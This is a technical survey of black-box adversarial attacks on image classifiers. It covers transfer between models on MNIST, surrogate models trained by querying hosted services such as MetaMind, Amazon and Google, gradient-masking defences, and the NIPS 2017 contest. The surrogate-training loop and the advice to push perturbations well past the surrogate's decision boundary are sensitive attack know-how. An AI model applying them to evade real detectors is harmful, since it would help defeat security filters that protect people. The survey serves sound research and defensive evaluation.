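Biggio and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files got through. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could almost always evade a linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Attacks on the classifiers succeeded slightly less often when the attacker had only the surrogate. Against a linear model, the attacker keeps adding the most heavily weighted keyword until its count reaches a cap, then moves on to the next, so a surrogate that ranks the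 top few keywords correctly is enough.

The attacker queried the target to label the 100 files. But using the true labels instead gave similar results, because the target classified almost all of those files correctly.

Neural networks were harder to evade, even when the attacker had full knowledge of them. Their score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so the attacker often had no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards resemblance to known harmless files, to guide the search where the score is flat. This helped against neural networks with or without full knowledge, but it made the attack on linear models less direct. The surrogate and the target were of the same type in every test, so the results don't show whether examples carry over between different kinds of model.

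### Six models of the same digits

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between different designs. They trained six models on MNIST:

- three linear classifiers, which differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights;
- two neural networks, with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each;
- an autoencoder model, whose layer of 400 units first learned to reconstruct digits and then fed a linear classifier.

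For each model, they used their L-BFGS search to find small perturbations that made it misclassify the training images. They then gave the altered images to the other five models. Each percentage below is the error rate of the model named at the top of the column. Size is the root mean square change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Examples made on | Size | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | Network 100 | Network 200 | Autoencoder |
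|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Network 100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Network 200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
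| Random noise | 0.1 | 5% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Nothing (unaltered images) | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Transfer was clearest from the linear classifier with strong weight decay to the 100-unit network. The network misclassified 48.1% of the adversarial images made for the linear classifier, although it made no mistakes on the originals and misclassified only 5% of images with random noise twice as large as the adversarial perturbation. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters far more than its size.

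Other error rates in the table don't reflect transfer, even where they are high. The linear classifier with strong decay misclassified 21.1% of the images made to fool the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered ones. Its error rate was only 18.3% on images with weak random noise, so differences of two or three points in this table mean little.

Transfer also depends on direction. Examples made on the linear classifier with strong decay fooled the one with weak decay 71.9% of the time, while transfer in the other direction barely exceeded the baseline, perhaps partly because the first set of perturbations was more than twice as large. Examples made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, against 6.6% in the other direction. Perturbation size is unlikely to explain this difference, since the two networks' perturbations were nearly equal in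 size. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) later identified the complexity of the surrogate as one of the main factors in transfer.

### Networks trained on separate halves of the data

All six models had been trained on the same images, which alone might have explained their shared weaknesses. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with 123 and 456. They trained a third network, again with 100 and 100 units, on the second half. Each network misclassified about 2% of the test images. This time, the attack started from the test images.

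They also tried larger perturbations, keeping the direction of each one but stretching it to a size of 0.1.

| Examples made on | Size | 100–100, first half | 123–456, first half | 100–100, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–100, first half | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| 123–456, first half | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 100–100, second half | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
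| 100–100, first half, stretched | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| 123–456, first half, stretched | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| 100–100, second half, stretched | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the original size, the perturbations transferred only weakly between the halves. Examples made on the 100–100 network trained on the first half caused a 5.9% error rate in its counterpart trained on the second half, compared with 2.4% for random noise. Enlarging the same perturbations by about two-thirds raised the rate to 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. The search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so a target whose boundary lies slightly further out still classifies the image correctly. An attacker who wants examples to transfer should therefore push them well past the surrogate's boundary.

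Different training data reduced transfer more than a different architecture did. The stretched examples from the first 100–100 network fooled the network with a different architecture but the same data 98% of the time, and the one with the same architecture but different data 43% of the time. With only three networks, though, this is only a rough pattern. Examples from the network trained on the second half of the data worked better against the 123–456 network than against the first 100–100 network, even though the latter had the same architecture as their source.

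### Transfer across learning techniques

Szegedy and colleagues used only linear classifiers and neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested a wider range of models on MNIST before attacking classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The MNIST models were neural networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on individual pixels, and nearest neighbours gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

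The fast gradient sign method works directly on neural networks and logistic regression, but the other techniques needed adjustments:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradient, because its answer jumps when a different training image becomes the closest. Papernot and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version in which every training image votes and closer ones count for more.
- For a support vector machine, they moved the image straight away from the correct class, at right angles to the boundary: x′ = x − ε · w/‖w‖, where w holds the weights for that class.
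- For a decision tree, they looked for a nearby branch that ends in a different class and changed only the pixels that the questions on the way there ask about.

Papernot and colleagues first measured intra-technique transfer, between models of the same kind. They split 50,000 training images into five separate sets and trained one model of each kind on each set, 25 in all. They then made 10,000 adversarial examples from each model, adjusting the attack so that nearly all of them fooled that model. The transfer rate was always above 94% between logistic regression models and at least 49% between neural networks. It was lower for the other three techniques. They attributed the lower rates to the wide margins of support vector machines and to the lack of gradients in trees and nearest neighbours.

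Different perturbation sizes may also explain the support vector machines' results. Their perturbations had a Euclidean length of 1.5, or a root mean square of about 0.05 over 784 pixels. The fast gradient sign method changed pixels by up to 0.3. Even if half the pixels couldn't change, its perturbations would still be about four times as large, so the comparison doesn't show that margins protect a model.

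For cross-technique transfer, between models of different kinds, they trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images. They also added an ensemble that takes a vote among the five. This time they matched the average size of the perturbations, except for those made on the decision tree, which were about a tenth as large as the others. These are the most telling results:

| Examples made on | Target | Misclassified |
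|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Support vector machine | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Ensemble of all five | 44.14% |
| Range over all sources | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Range over all sources | Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

The decision tree was the most vulnerable target even though it has no gradient, so lacking a gradient does not protect a model from adversarial examples made using another model. The neural network was the least vulnerable, and nearest neighbours was also fairly resistant. These two probably explain why the ensemble did better than its weakest members. If both classify a digit correctly, the other three models can outvote them only by agreeing on the same wrong digit.

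The neural network's low rates may partly reflect a weak attack. Papernot and colleagues note that logistic regression was a better source of examples than the neural network, except against neural networks. The highest of the network's rates, 38.27%, therefore probably comes from testing examples on the same network used to make them. If so, the one-step attack failed on most digits even with full access, and a stronger attack might also have transferred better.

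### How to read a transfer rate

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 digits. The surrogate misreads 800 of the altered digits, and the target misreads 450, including 430 of those 800. The target had already misread 80 of the digits before anyone altered them, and it still does. This one experiment supports three different transfer rates:

- 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, if every altered digit counts.
- 430 out of 800, or 54%, if only the digits that fooled the surrogate count.
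- 370 out of 920, or 40%, if only the digits that the target originally read correctly count.

The last figure best measures the damage the attack did. The second is most useful to an attacker who can discard failures before sending anything to the target.

Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every image, so they had no failures to discard. Papernot and colleagues counted every example they produced, whether or not it fooled the surrogate. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture summary, Goodfellow (2018) defends counting failures. He defines an adversarial example by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, because if the definition required success, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

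Papernot and colleagues treat the baseline inconsistently. In words, they define the transfer rate as the proportion of examples that the target misclassifies. Their formula instead counts the inputs on which the target's answer changes:

Ω(f, f′) = |{ x ∈ X : f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δ) }|

Here f is the surrogate, f′ the target and X the set of test inputs. If the target classifies a 4 as a 9 both before and after the attack, it counts under the definition in words but not under the formula. The difference hardly matters for a rate of 91% but can account for most of a rate of 5%.

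A transfer rate also means little without the perturbation budget, as the rise from 5.9% to 43% shows. The best comparison is with random noise of the same size on the same target, which, of the two teams, only Szegedy and colleagues included. BothSzegedy's and Papernot's teams counted any wrong answer as a success, so their figures don't measure targeted attacks.

### What digits could settle

Papernot and colleagues chose MNIST partly because its images are small enough, at 784 pixels, for all five techniques to work reasonably well. The results show that adversarial examples can transfer between models, even very different kinds, and that random noise of similar size does not explain this.

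These MNIST results are a poor guide to how often adversarial examples would transfer between models that classify photographs. A linear classifier reads more than 90% of MNIST digits correctly, so quite different models may rely on the same simple patterns, and this may not be true for harder tasks. The perturbations allowed on MNIST are also too large for photographs. A change of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 is about 77 brightness levels out of 255, and in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the noise was starting to spoil photographs for people at around 32. Transfer between large image models was measured later.

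The surrogates also had the advantage of training data similar to the target's. Even when they learned from separate images, those images came from the same collection and were prepared in the same way. An attacker who has to gather their own data may do worse and, without querying the target, can't find out which examples will work. Goodfellow writes that such an attacker relies partly on luck, but that one who can query the target can raise the transfer rate by training the surrogate to imitate it.

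## Copying a remote classifier by querying it: MetaMind, Amazon and Google

An attacker who can query the target can use its answers as training labels for a surrogate model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a neural network that an online service had trained and hosted. Their attack is the main black-box method in the 2018 survey by Chakraborty and colleagues, and their attacker fits the survey's definition of adaptive. The attacker sees only labels, not scores, and tries to cause any wrong answer, not a particular one.

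### The training loop

With unlimited queries, an attacker could ask for the label of every possible input. This is hopeless even for MNIST digits. If each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would still be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶. Papernot and colleagues also tried sending random noise, but surrogates trained on the answers learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. They therefore started from a few real examples and used the surrogate to choose the next queries:

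1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of model that suits the task. For images, this is usually a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and go back to step 3.

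After the last round, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and shows the results to the target.

Papernot and colleagues call step 5 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If Sₖ is the set of images after k rounds, the next set is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { x + λ · sign( Jac(x)[O(x)] ) : x ∈ Sₖ }

O(x) is the label the target gave to x. Jac(x) is the surrogate's Jacobian, and the square brackets indicate its row for the target's label. This row shows how fast the surrogate's output for that class changes as each individual pixel gets brighter. The step size λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments.

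For example, suppose the target labels an image as a 7. The surrogate's output for 7 rises by 0.8 per unit of brightness at one pixel and falls by 0.02 at another. To make the new image, the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, both by 0.1, because only the sign of each slope matters, as in the fast gradient sign method. The attacker then queries the target for the new image's label, since it may no longer be 7.

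A positive step produces an image that the surrogate classifies as a 7 with more confidence. If the target labels that image differently, its label corrects a mistake in the surrogate. A negative step moves the image towards the boundary with another class. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds made the surrogate's labels match the target's more often. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the valid range, and clipping them back wastes the step.

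### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the set, and only the new images need labels, so the number of queries equals the size of the final set. Six rounds starting from 100 images take 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries. Ten rounds would take 102,400, more than the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set.

In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues limited this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first three rounds double the set as before, to 800 images. Each of the other seven rounds then adds a new version of only 400 randomly drawn images:

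100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600

Reservoir sampling saves queries but makes the surrogate agree less often with its target. After nine rounds, a neural-network surrogate trained with the alternating step gave the same label as a neural-network target on 89.28% of test images. Adding reservoir sampling lowered this to 82.90%, still above the 78.01% for the basic method, which used neither change. For a decision tree, adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement from 61.10% to 48.62%.

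The attack requires a gradient only from the surrogate. Neural networks and logistic regression both worked as surrogates for most kinds of target, but support vector machines did not. Papernot and colleagues had to adapt the augmentation step for support vector machines, and the resulting surrogates agreed with neural-network and logistic-regression targets on about 12% of images, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits.

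### MetaMind

Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks automatically. After 36 hours it returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. The researchers could send the classifier images and receive labels, but the service gave them no information about its architecture or training algorithm.

They trained two surrogates. One started from 150 images in the MNIST test set, which the target had not seen in training. The other started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, to check that the attack didn't depend on having MNIST images. By the doubling formula, six rounds took 9,600 queries for the first surrogate and 6,400 for the second.

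They then applied the fast gradient sign method to 10,000 test images, with a maximum change per pixel (ε) of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

| | 150 MNIST images | 100 digits drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's accuracy before augmentation | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| After two rounds | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| After four rounds | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| After six rounds | 81.20% | 67.00% |
| Altered digits that MetaMind's network misclassified | 84.24% | 78.72% |

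These transfer rates include the 5% or so of digits that the network would have misread without alteration. The attacker also could not choose which wrong answer the network gave. As the budget grew, the network read most digits as 4s or 8s.

Adversarial examples made with a surrogate that misclassified one in three ordinary digits could still fool a network that misclassified one in twenty. The attacker only needs the surrogate's gradient to point in roughly the same direction as the target's, and Papernot and colleagues found that the two were correlated.

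They go further and write that there is no strong correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate. Their evidence comes from three surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier, the least accurate of which had a transfer rate about as high as the others or higher. But their tests of nine surrogate designs on MNIST suggest the opposite. The least accurate designs, at around 70%, had transfer rates of 43% to 54%, while the most accurate, at 83%, reached 76%. Across all nine, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is about 0.88. It is still about 0.8 without the most accurate design, which had the same architecture as the target.

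The size of the perturbation matters even more. On a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the transfer rate rose from 22.35% at ε = 0.25 to 85.22% at ε = 0.5. They also tried the saliency-map attack, which changes a few pixels a lot. Its average transfer rate rose from 14.70% when it altered 7.14% of the pixels to 55.53% when it altered 28.57%. In the earlier test with human readers, accuracy dropped to 71% once more than about 14% of the pixels had changed, so some of the examples that transferred best were probably hard for people to read too.

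### Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues also trained digit classifiers on Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API, which both built models automatically from uploaded data. Amazon's classifier was 92.17% accurate and Google's about 92%. The team attacked each one with two kinds of surrogate, starting from 100 MNIST test images. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

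| Queries | Amazon, neural-network surrogate | Amazon, logistic-regression surrogate | Google, neural-network surrogate | Google, logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with alternating steps and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

After the experiment, they learned from Amazon's documentation that the service used logistic regression. This explains why a logistic-regression surrogate did so well after only 800 queries. Google had not disclosed its technique.

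Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, but the team ignored the probabilities to stay within the label-only setting. Vassilev and colleagues mistakenly say that these surrogates were trained with score-based queries.

The team reported the attacks to all three companies and noted that they had caused no damage, because the team had attacked only models created for its own accounts. This also limits what the results show about real products. The services chose the training method, so the attackers did not know it, but the attackers had supplied the training data. Except for the trackpad digits, the images used to start training the surrogates came from the same collection as that data. No company relied on these classifiers, and nobody was watching for suspicious queries.

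### Defences that hide the gradient

Gradient masking, which hides the target's gradient, can stop a direct attack but offers little protection against an attacker who uses a copied model and never needs that gradient. Masking may leave the loss completely flat around an image, with a sudden jump a short distance away. The gradient at the image is then zero, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow, even though the wrong answer is close by. A surrogate trained on the target's labels will probably put its own boundary near the jump, but with a slope leading up to it. The attacker follows that slope and then tries the resulting image on the target.

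Papernot and colleagues tested the surrogate attack against defensive distillation, which Papernot had helped to invent. A distilled network learns from another network's softened probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how soft they are. The researchers trained MNIST targets at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when computed directly on these targets, but it succeeded at every temperature when computed on a surrogate. Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation, but they used full access to the network and a better loss, neither of which the surrogate attack needed.

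Adversarial training gave more mixed results. Papernot and colleagues trained target models on one-step adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.15 or 0.3, then attacked the models both directly and through a surrogate.

| Budget in training | Budget of the attack | Success of the direct attack | Success through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
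| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With training at 0.15, the surrogate attack did better than the direct attack, which has full access to the model. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, because an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it. With training at 0.3, the surrogate attack almost completely failed when it altered digits by 0.3, and it did worse than the direct attack when the alteration was 0.4. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training against large perturbations makes a model more robust, while training against very small ones only masks the gradient.

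The test doesn't fully support this conclusion. They attacked the network trained at 0.15 only with budgets at least twice that size, so they didn't measure how well it resisted perturbations of the size it was trained on. The 1.31% also applies only to the one-step method. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on large one-step perturbations had no robustness to the iterated attack.

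Papernot and colleagues couldn't run proper adversarial training on Google's service because it gave them no control over the training steps. They approximated it by adding a large batch of adversarial examples to the training data and having the service train a new model. They then trained a new surrogate for that model and used it to make adversarial examples. Google's new model misclassified 94.2% of these examples after three rounds of augmentation and 100% after six.

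Later researchers with full access to a model also learned to get round masked gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the defended model as usual but approximates its gradient in the backward pass. It defeated several defences that rely on masking.

### A gradient-disrupting defence from 2026

Researchers still propose defences of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error instead of showing them the correct label. For each training image, the network picks a class and receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice or 0 for a wrong one. Half the time, the procedure replaces the network's choice with a random class. This makes the training signal noisy, and the finished network has small gradients that change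 direction from one attack step to the next.

Zou and colleagues attacked these networks with projected gradient descent, an adaptive version of it from the AutoAttack test suite, and the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They also transferred adversarial examples from a conventionally trained network with the same architecture. The table shows the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. In the third column, the reinforcement-learning network also had adversarial training.

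| Attack | Conventional training | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 5.00% | 55.77% | 48.63% |
| Adaptive projected gradient descent | 15.42% | 16.71% | 36.27% |
| Examples from a conventional network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 30.88% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 32.41% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy against standard projected gradient descent from 5% to 56%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. Nearly all of the advantage disappeared against the other attacks. Zou and colleagues also conclude that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. Distillation followed a very similar pattern ten years earlier.

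Adversarial examples made on a reinforcement-learning network transferred badly, even to other networks of the same kind, so an attacker would do better to train an ordinary surrogate.

In the main test, Zou and colleagues allowed large perturbations, with a Euclidean length of up to 7. For a CIFAR-10 image, that means an average change of up to about 32 brightness levels out of 255. Changes that large seem likely to be visible, though Zou and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. Training the defence takes about 300 minutes for this small network, compared with 20 for conventional training.

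### Beyond digits

MNIST is an easy case for copying a model because the inputs are small and a hundred images cover the ten classes reasonably well. Papernot and colleagues expected larger inputs and more complex models to require more queries, and their traffic-sign test supports this.

For that test they trained a target on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The surrogates started from 500 or 1,000 images, which doubled in each of six rounds of augmentation. At ε = 0.3, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs fooled the target. But starting from 1,000 images, this takes 64,000 queries, and the target was trained on only 35,000 photographs. An attacker who could collect and label that many signs might as well train a surrogate on them directly.

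Copying an ImageNet classifier would take far more queries. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so starting with ten images per class means 10,000 images, and doubling that set six times brings the total to 640,000 queries. Reservoir sampling would reduce this, but Papernot and colleagues tested it only on digits.

Later work trained surrogates without any starting images. In the usual design, a second network generates images, the target labels them, and the surrogate trains on those labels. The generator learns to produce images on which the surrogate and the target are likely to disagree. This approach needs more queries, because the generator starts out producing noise and needs many labels before its images become informative.

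### Contract And Conquer

An attacker who wants to alter one particular photograph needs only a surrogate that behaves like the target model near that photograph. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) built an attack on this idea and proved that, under certain assumptions, it succeeds within a fixed number of rounds.

The attacker starts with 10,000 images from a separate collection, keeps the 299 closest to the chosen photograph, and adds the photograph itself. The target labels these 300 images, and the attacker trains a small surrogate on them. An iterated gradient attack then looks for an adversarial example on the surrogate, within a fixed distance of the photograph. The attack succeeds if the example also fools the target. Otherwise, the attacker adds the example to the training set with the target's label and retrains the surrogate. The next search must stay close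 to the failed example, and the allowed distance shrinks every round.

The proof depends on this shrinking. Let r be the radius of the original search region and t the factor, slightly below 1, by which the distance shrinks. In round j, the new attempt lies within r · tʲ⁻¹ of the previous one. Chistyakova and Pautov make three assumptions about the surrogate:

- Its outputs never change faster than some rate γ as the image changes.
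- It reproduces every answer in its training set with a clear margin, so that its probability for the recorded class beats every other class by more than 2m.
- The gradient attack finds an adversarial example on it in every round.

Once r · tʲ⁻¹ is smaller than m/γ, none of the surrogate's outputs can differ by as much as m between the last two attempts. That isn't enough to overcome the margin, so the surrogate must give both attempts the same class. This class is wrong, because the newest attempt fools the surrogate. But the surrogate also reproduces the target's recorded answer to the previous attempt, so the target must have got that one wrong as well. The attacker therefore has an adversarial example for the target after at most about

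ln(rγ/m) / ln(1/t)

rounds.

In the experiments, the attacker had 500 queries per ImageNet photograph and used 300 of them on the starting images. Chistyakova and Pautov set r to 0.125 and t to 0.99 but give no values for γ or m, so it is unclear whether the guarantee ever applied within the query limit. If γ were 100 and m were 0.1, for instance, the formula would give about 480 rounds.

The third assumption is a bigger problem. Suppose the target classifies every attempt correctly. The surrogate then learns the correct class for each one, with a margin, and by the same calculation it must give the correct class to everything nearby. Once the search region is small enough, it contains no adversarial example for the surrogate, and the assumption fails. The proof therefore can't show that a given target is vulnerable. If the target is robust around the photograph, no attack can succeed there,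 and the guarantee doesn't apply. Chistyakova and Pautov consider the assumption checkable in practice, but they also suggest that future work weaken it.

In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, using only the target's labels, the method succeeded every time against both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.153 for the convolutional network, compared with 0.180 for the best competing method. Two attacks designed for transformers needed smaller changes by Euclidean distance, although one succeeded on only 75% of the photographs.

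The average change of 0.153 is larger than the search radius of 0.125 that Chistyakova and Pautov report, and they do not explain the difference. It equals about 39 brightness levels out of 255, while noise began to spoil photographs at about 32 levels in Kurakin and colleagues' tests. The results show that copying a model locally can work on ImageNet with a few hundred queries, but they do not show that the changes to the images can be invisible.

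The two approaches suit different attackers. The 2016 method took at least 800 queries to copy a digit classifier, but the attacker could then alter any number of digits without more queries. Contract And Conquer used about 490 queries per photograph and had to start again for each new one.

### Do real attackers copy models?

In at least one case, researchers used a copied model to evade a commercial security product, an email filter made by Proofpoint. The filter left its scores in the headers of emails, and the researchers trained their model to imitate those scores. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

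The US National Vulnerability Database listed the weakness in March 2020. Proofpoint accepted in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the weakness affected every version of the email product, but rated its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to Proofpoint, the copied engine detected only spam, not viruses or other malware, and the engine's score was an intermediate value that did not by itself determine which emails were blocked. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a second engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its reply describes two obstacles that the MNIST experiments lacked: a target that changes while the attacker is copying it, and other filters that the copied model does not reproduce.

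Criminals may have little reason to go to this trouble. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had found hard to classify. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, rather than deliberate attempts to evade it. On some pages, attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, but Apruzzese and colleagues note that the tricks they found had been known for decades.

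Apruzzese and colleagues' conference slides mention 9,000 uncertain pages from July 2022, while Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600 for the same study.

The sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attacker with a good surrogate would aim for a page that the detector confidently accepts, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful than their title suggests. They write on their last slide about whether real attackers compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

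They also describe a practical obstacle to the training loop. Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system doesn't respond immediately, and its decision depends on several layers at once. An attacker who posts a test message may not find out how any one model classified it, which would leave them without reliable labels for training a surrogate.

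Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is one part of a larger pipeline. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, and just three gave any cost in dollars.

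The number of queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing pages, without using an optimisation algorithm or a surrogate.

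## Attacking without queries: Clarifai and the 2017 contest

An attacker who can't query the target, or doesn't want to raise suspicion by querying it, can use models that other people have trained. Many good ImageNet classifiers are free to download with their weights. The attacker makes an adversarial example on one or more of them and sends the target only the finished image. The early tests on digits showed that such examples can transfer, but not whether they would transfer between large photo classifiers.

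### Five public ImageNet classifiers

For *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues downloaded five networks: three ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so that any later error would be due to the attack.

For each photograph, they took 100 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, to raise the loss on one network. They controlled the size of the perturbation through the step length, without penalising it in the loss. Perturbations with a root mean square below 2 brightness levels out of 255 fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly. At about 23 levels, most transferred. The table shows how often each network misclassified the altered photographs.

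| Examples made on | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 87% | 82% | 81% | 89% |
| ResNet-101 | 81% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 100% | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 83% | 83% | 100% | 95% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% | 62% | 66% | 81% | 100% |

Each percentage point is a single photograph, so small differences mean little. Adversarial examples did not clearly transfer better between models that shared an architecture. ResNet-50 misclassified 83% of the examples made on VGG-16, compared with 82% and 79% of those made on the two larger ResNets.

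A single step along the gradient, scaled to the same size, worked about as well, with transfer rates of 75% to 93%. But these perturbations are large. A root mean square of 23 levels means that some pixels changed by at least 23 levels, and in the 2016 ImageNet tests by Kurakin's team, noise began to spoil photographs at a maximum change of about 32.

For targeted examples, Liu and colleagues gave each photograph a target class far in meaning from its real one. Examples made on a single network almost never caused another network to predict the target class.

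### Several surrogates at once

Their solution was to attack several networks together. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the objective, which in the notation used so far is:

minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ Fᵢ(x′)ₜ ) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖

Fᵢ(x′)ₜ is the probability that the i-th surrogate gives to the target class t. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the change. With two equally weighted surrogates, an image that gets 0.98 from one and 0.02 from the other has an average of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. An image that gets 0.8 from both has a loss of 0.22, so the search favours images that fool both. An image that fools several different networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen.

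To test this, Liu and colleagues treated each of the five networks in turn as the black box and attacked the other four (Gao, 2017). The network left out assigned the chosen class to a large proportion of the targeted examples, which nobody had achieved before. Untargeted examples also transferred better.

They then tried their images on Clarifai's commercial service. Unlike Papernot and colleagues, who had supplied the training data for the classifiers they attacked, Liu and colleagues did not know what data Clarifai had trained on or what type of model it used. They also did not query the service to build a surrogate. Both untargeted and targeted examples fooled the service.

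Clarifai's labels were also very different from ImageNet's, which made targeted success harder to define. The service might have no label that exactly matched the attacker's target, so someone had to judge whether its answer was close enough in meaning.

### The rules of the contest

Researchers who propose an attack or a defence usually choose what to test it against. To get a fairer test, Google Brain organised a contest for NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results.

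The contest had three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran against one another. An attack program received photographs and had to return altered versions without seeing any defence's answers. The final round used 5,000 new, secret photographs with the same classes as ImageNet.

For each batch of 100 photographs, the organisers randomly set the maximum change per pixel to 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255. They cut any larger change back to that limit. A program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per photograph, which limited how many surrogates and steps an attack could use.

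An untargeted attack scored a point each time a defence misclassified one of its images:

score = points / (number of defences × number of photographs)

A targeted attack scored only if the defence assigned the image to the target class. A defence scored a point for each altered image it classified correctly. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

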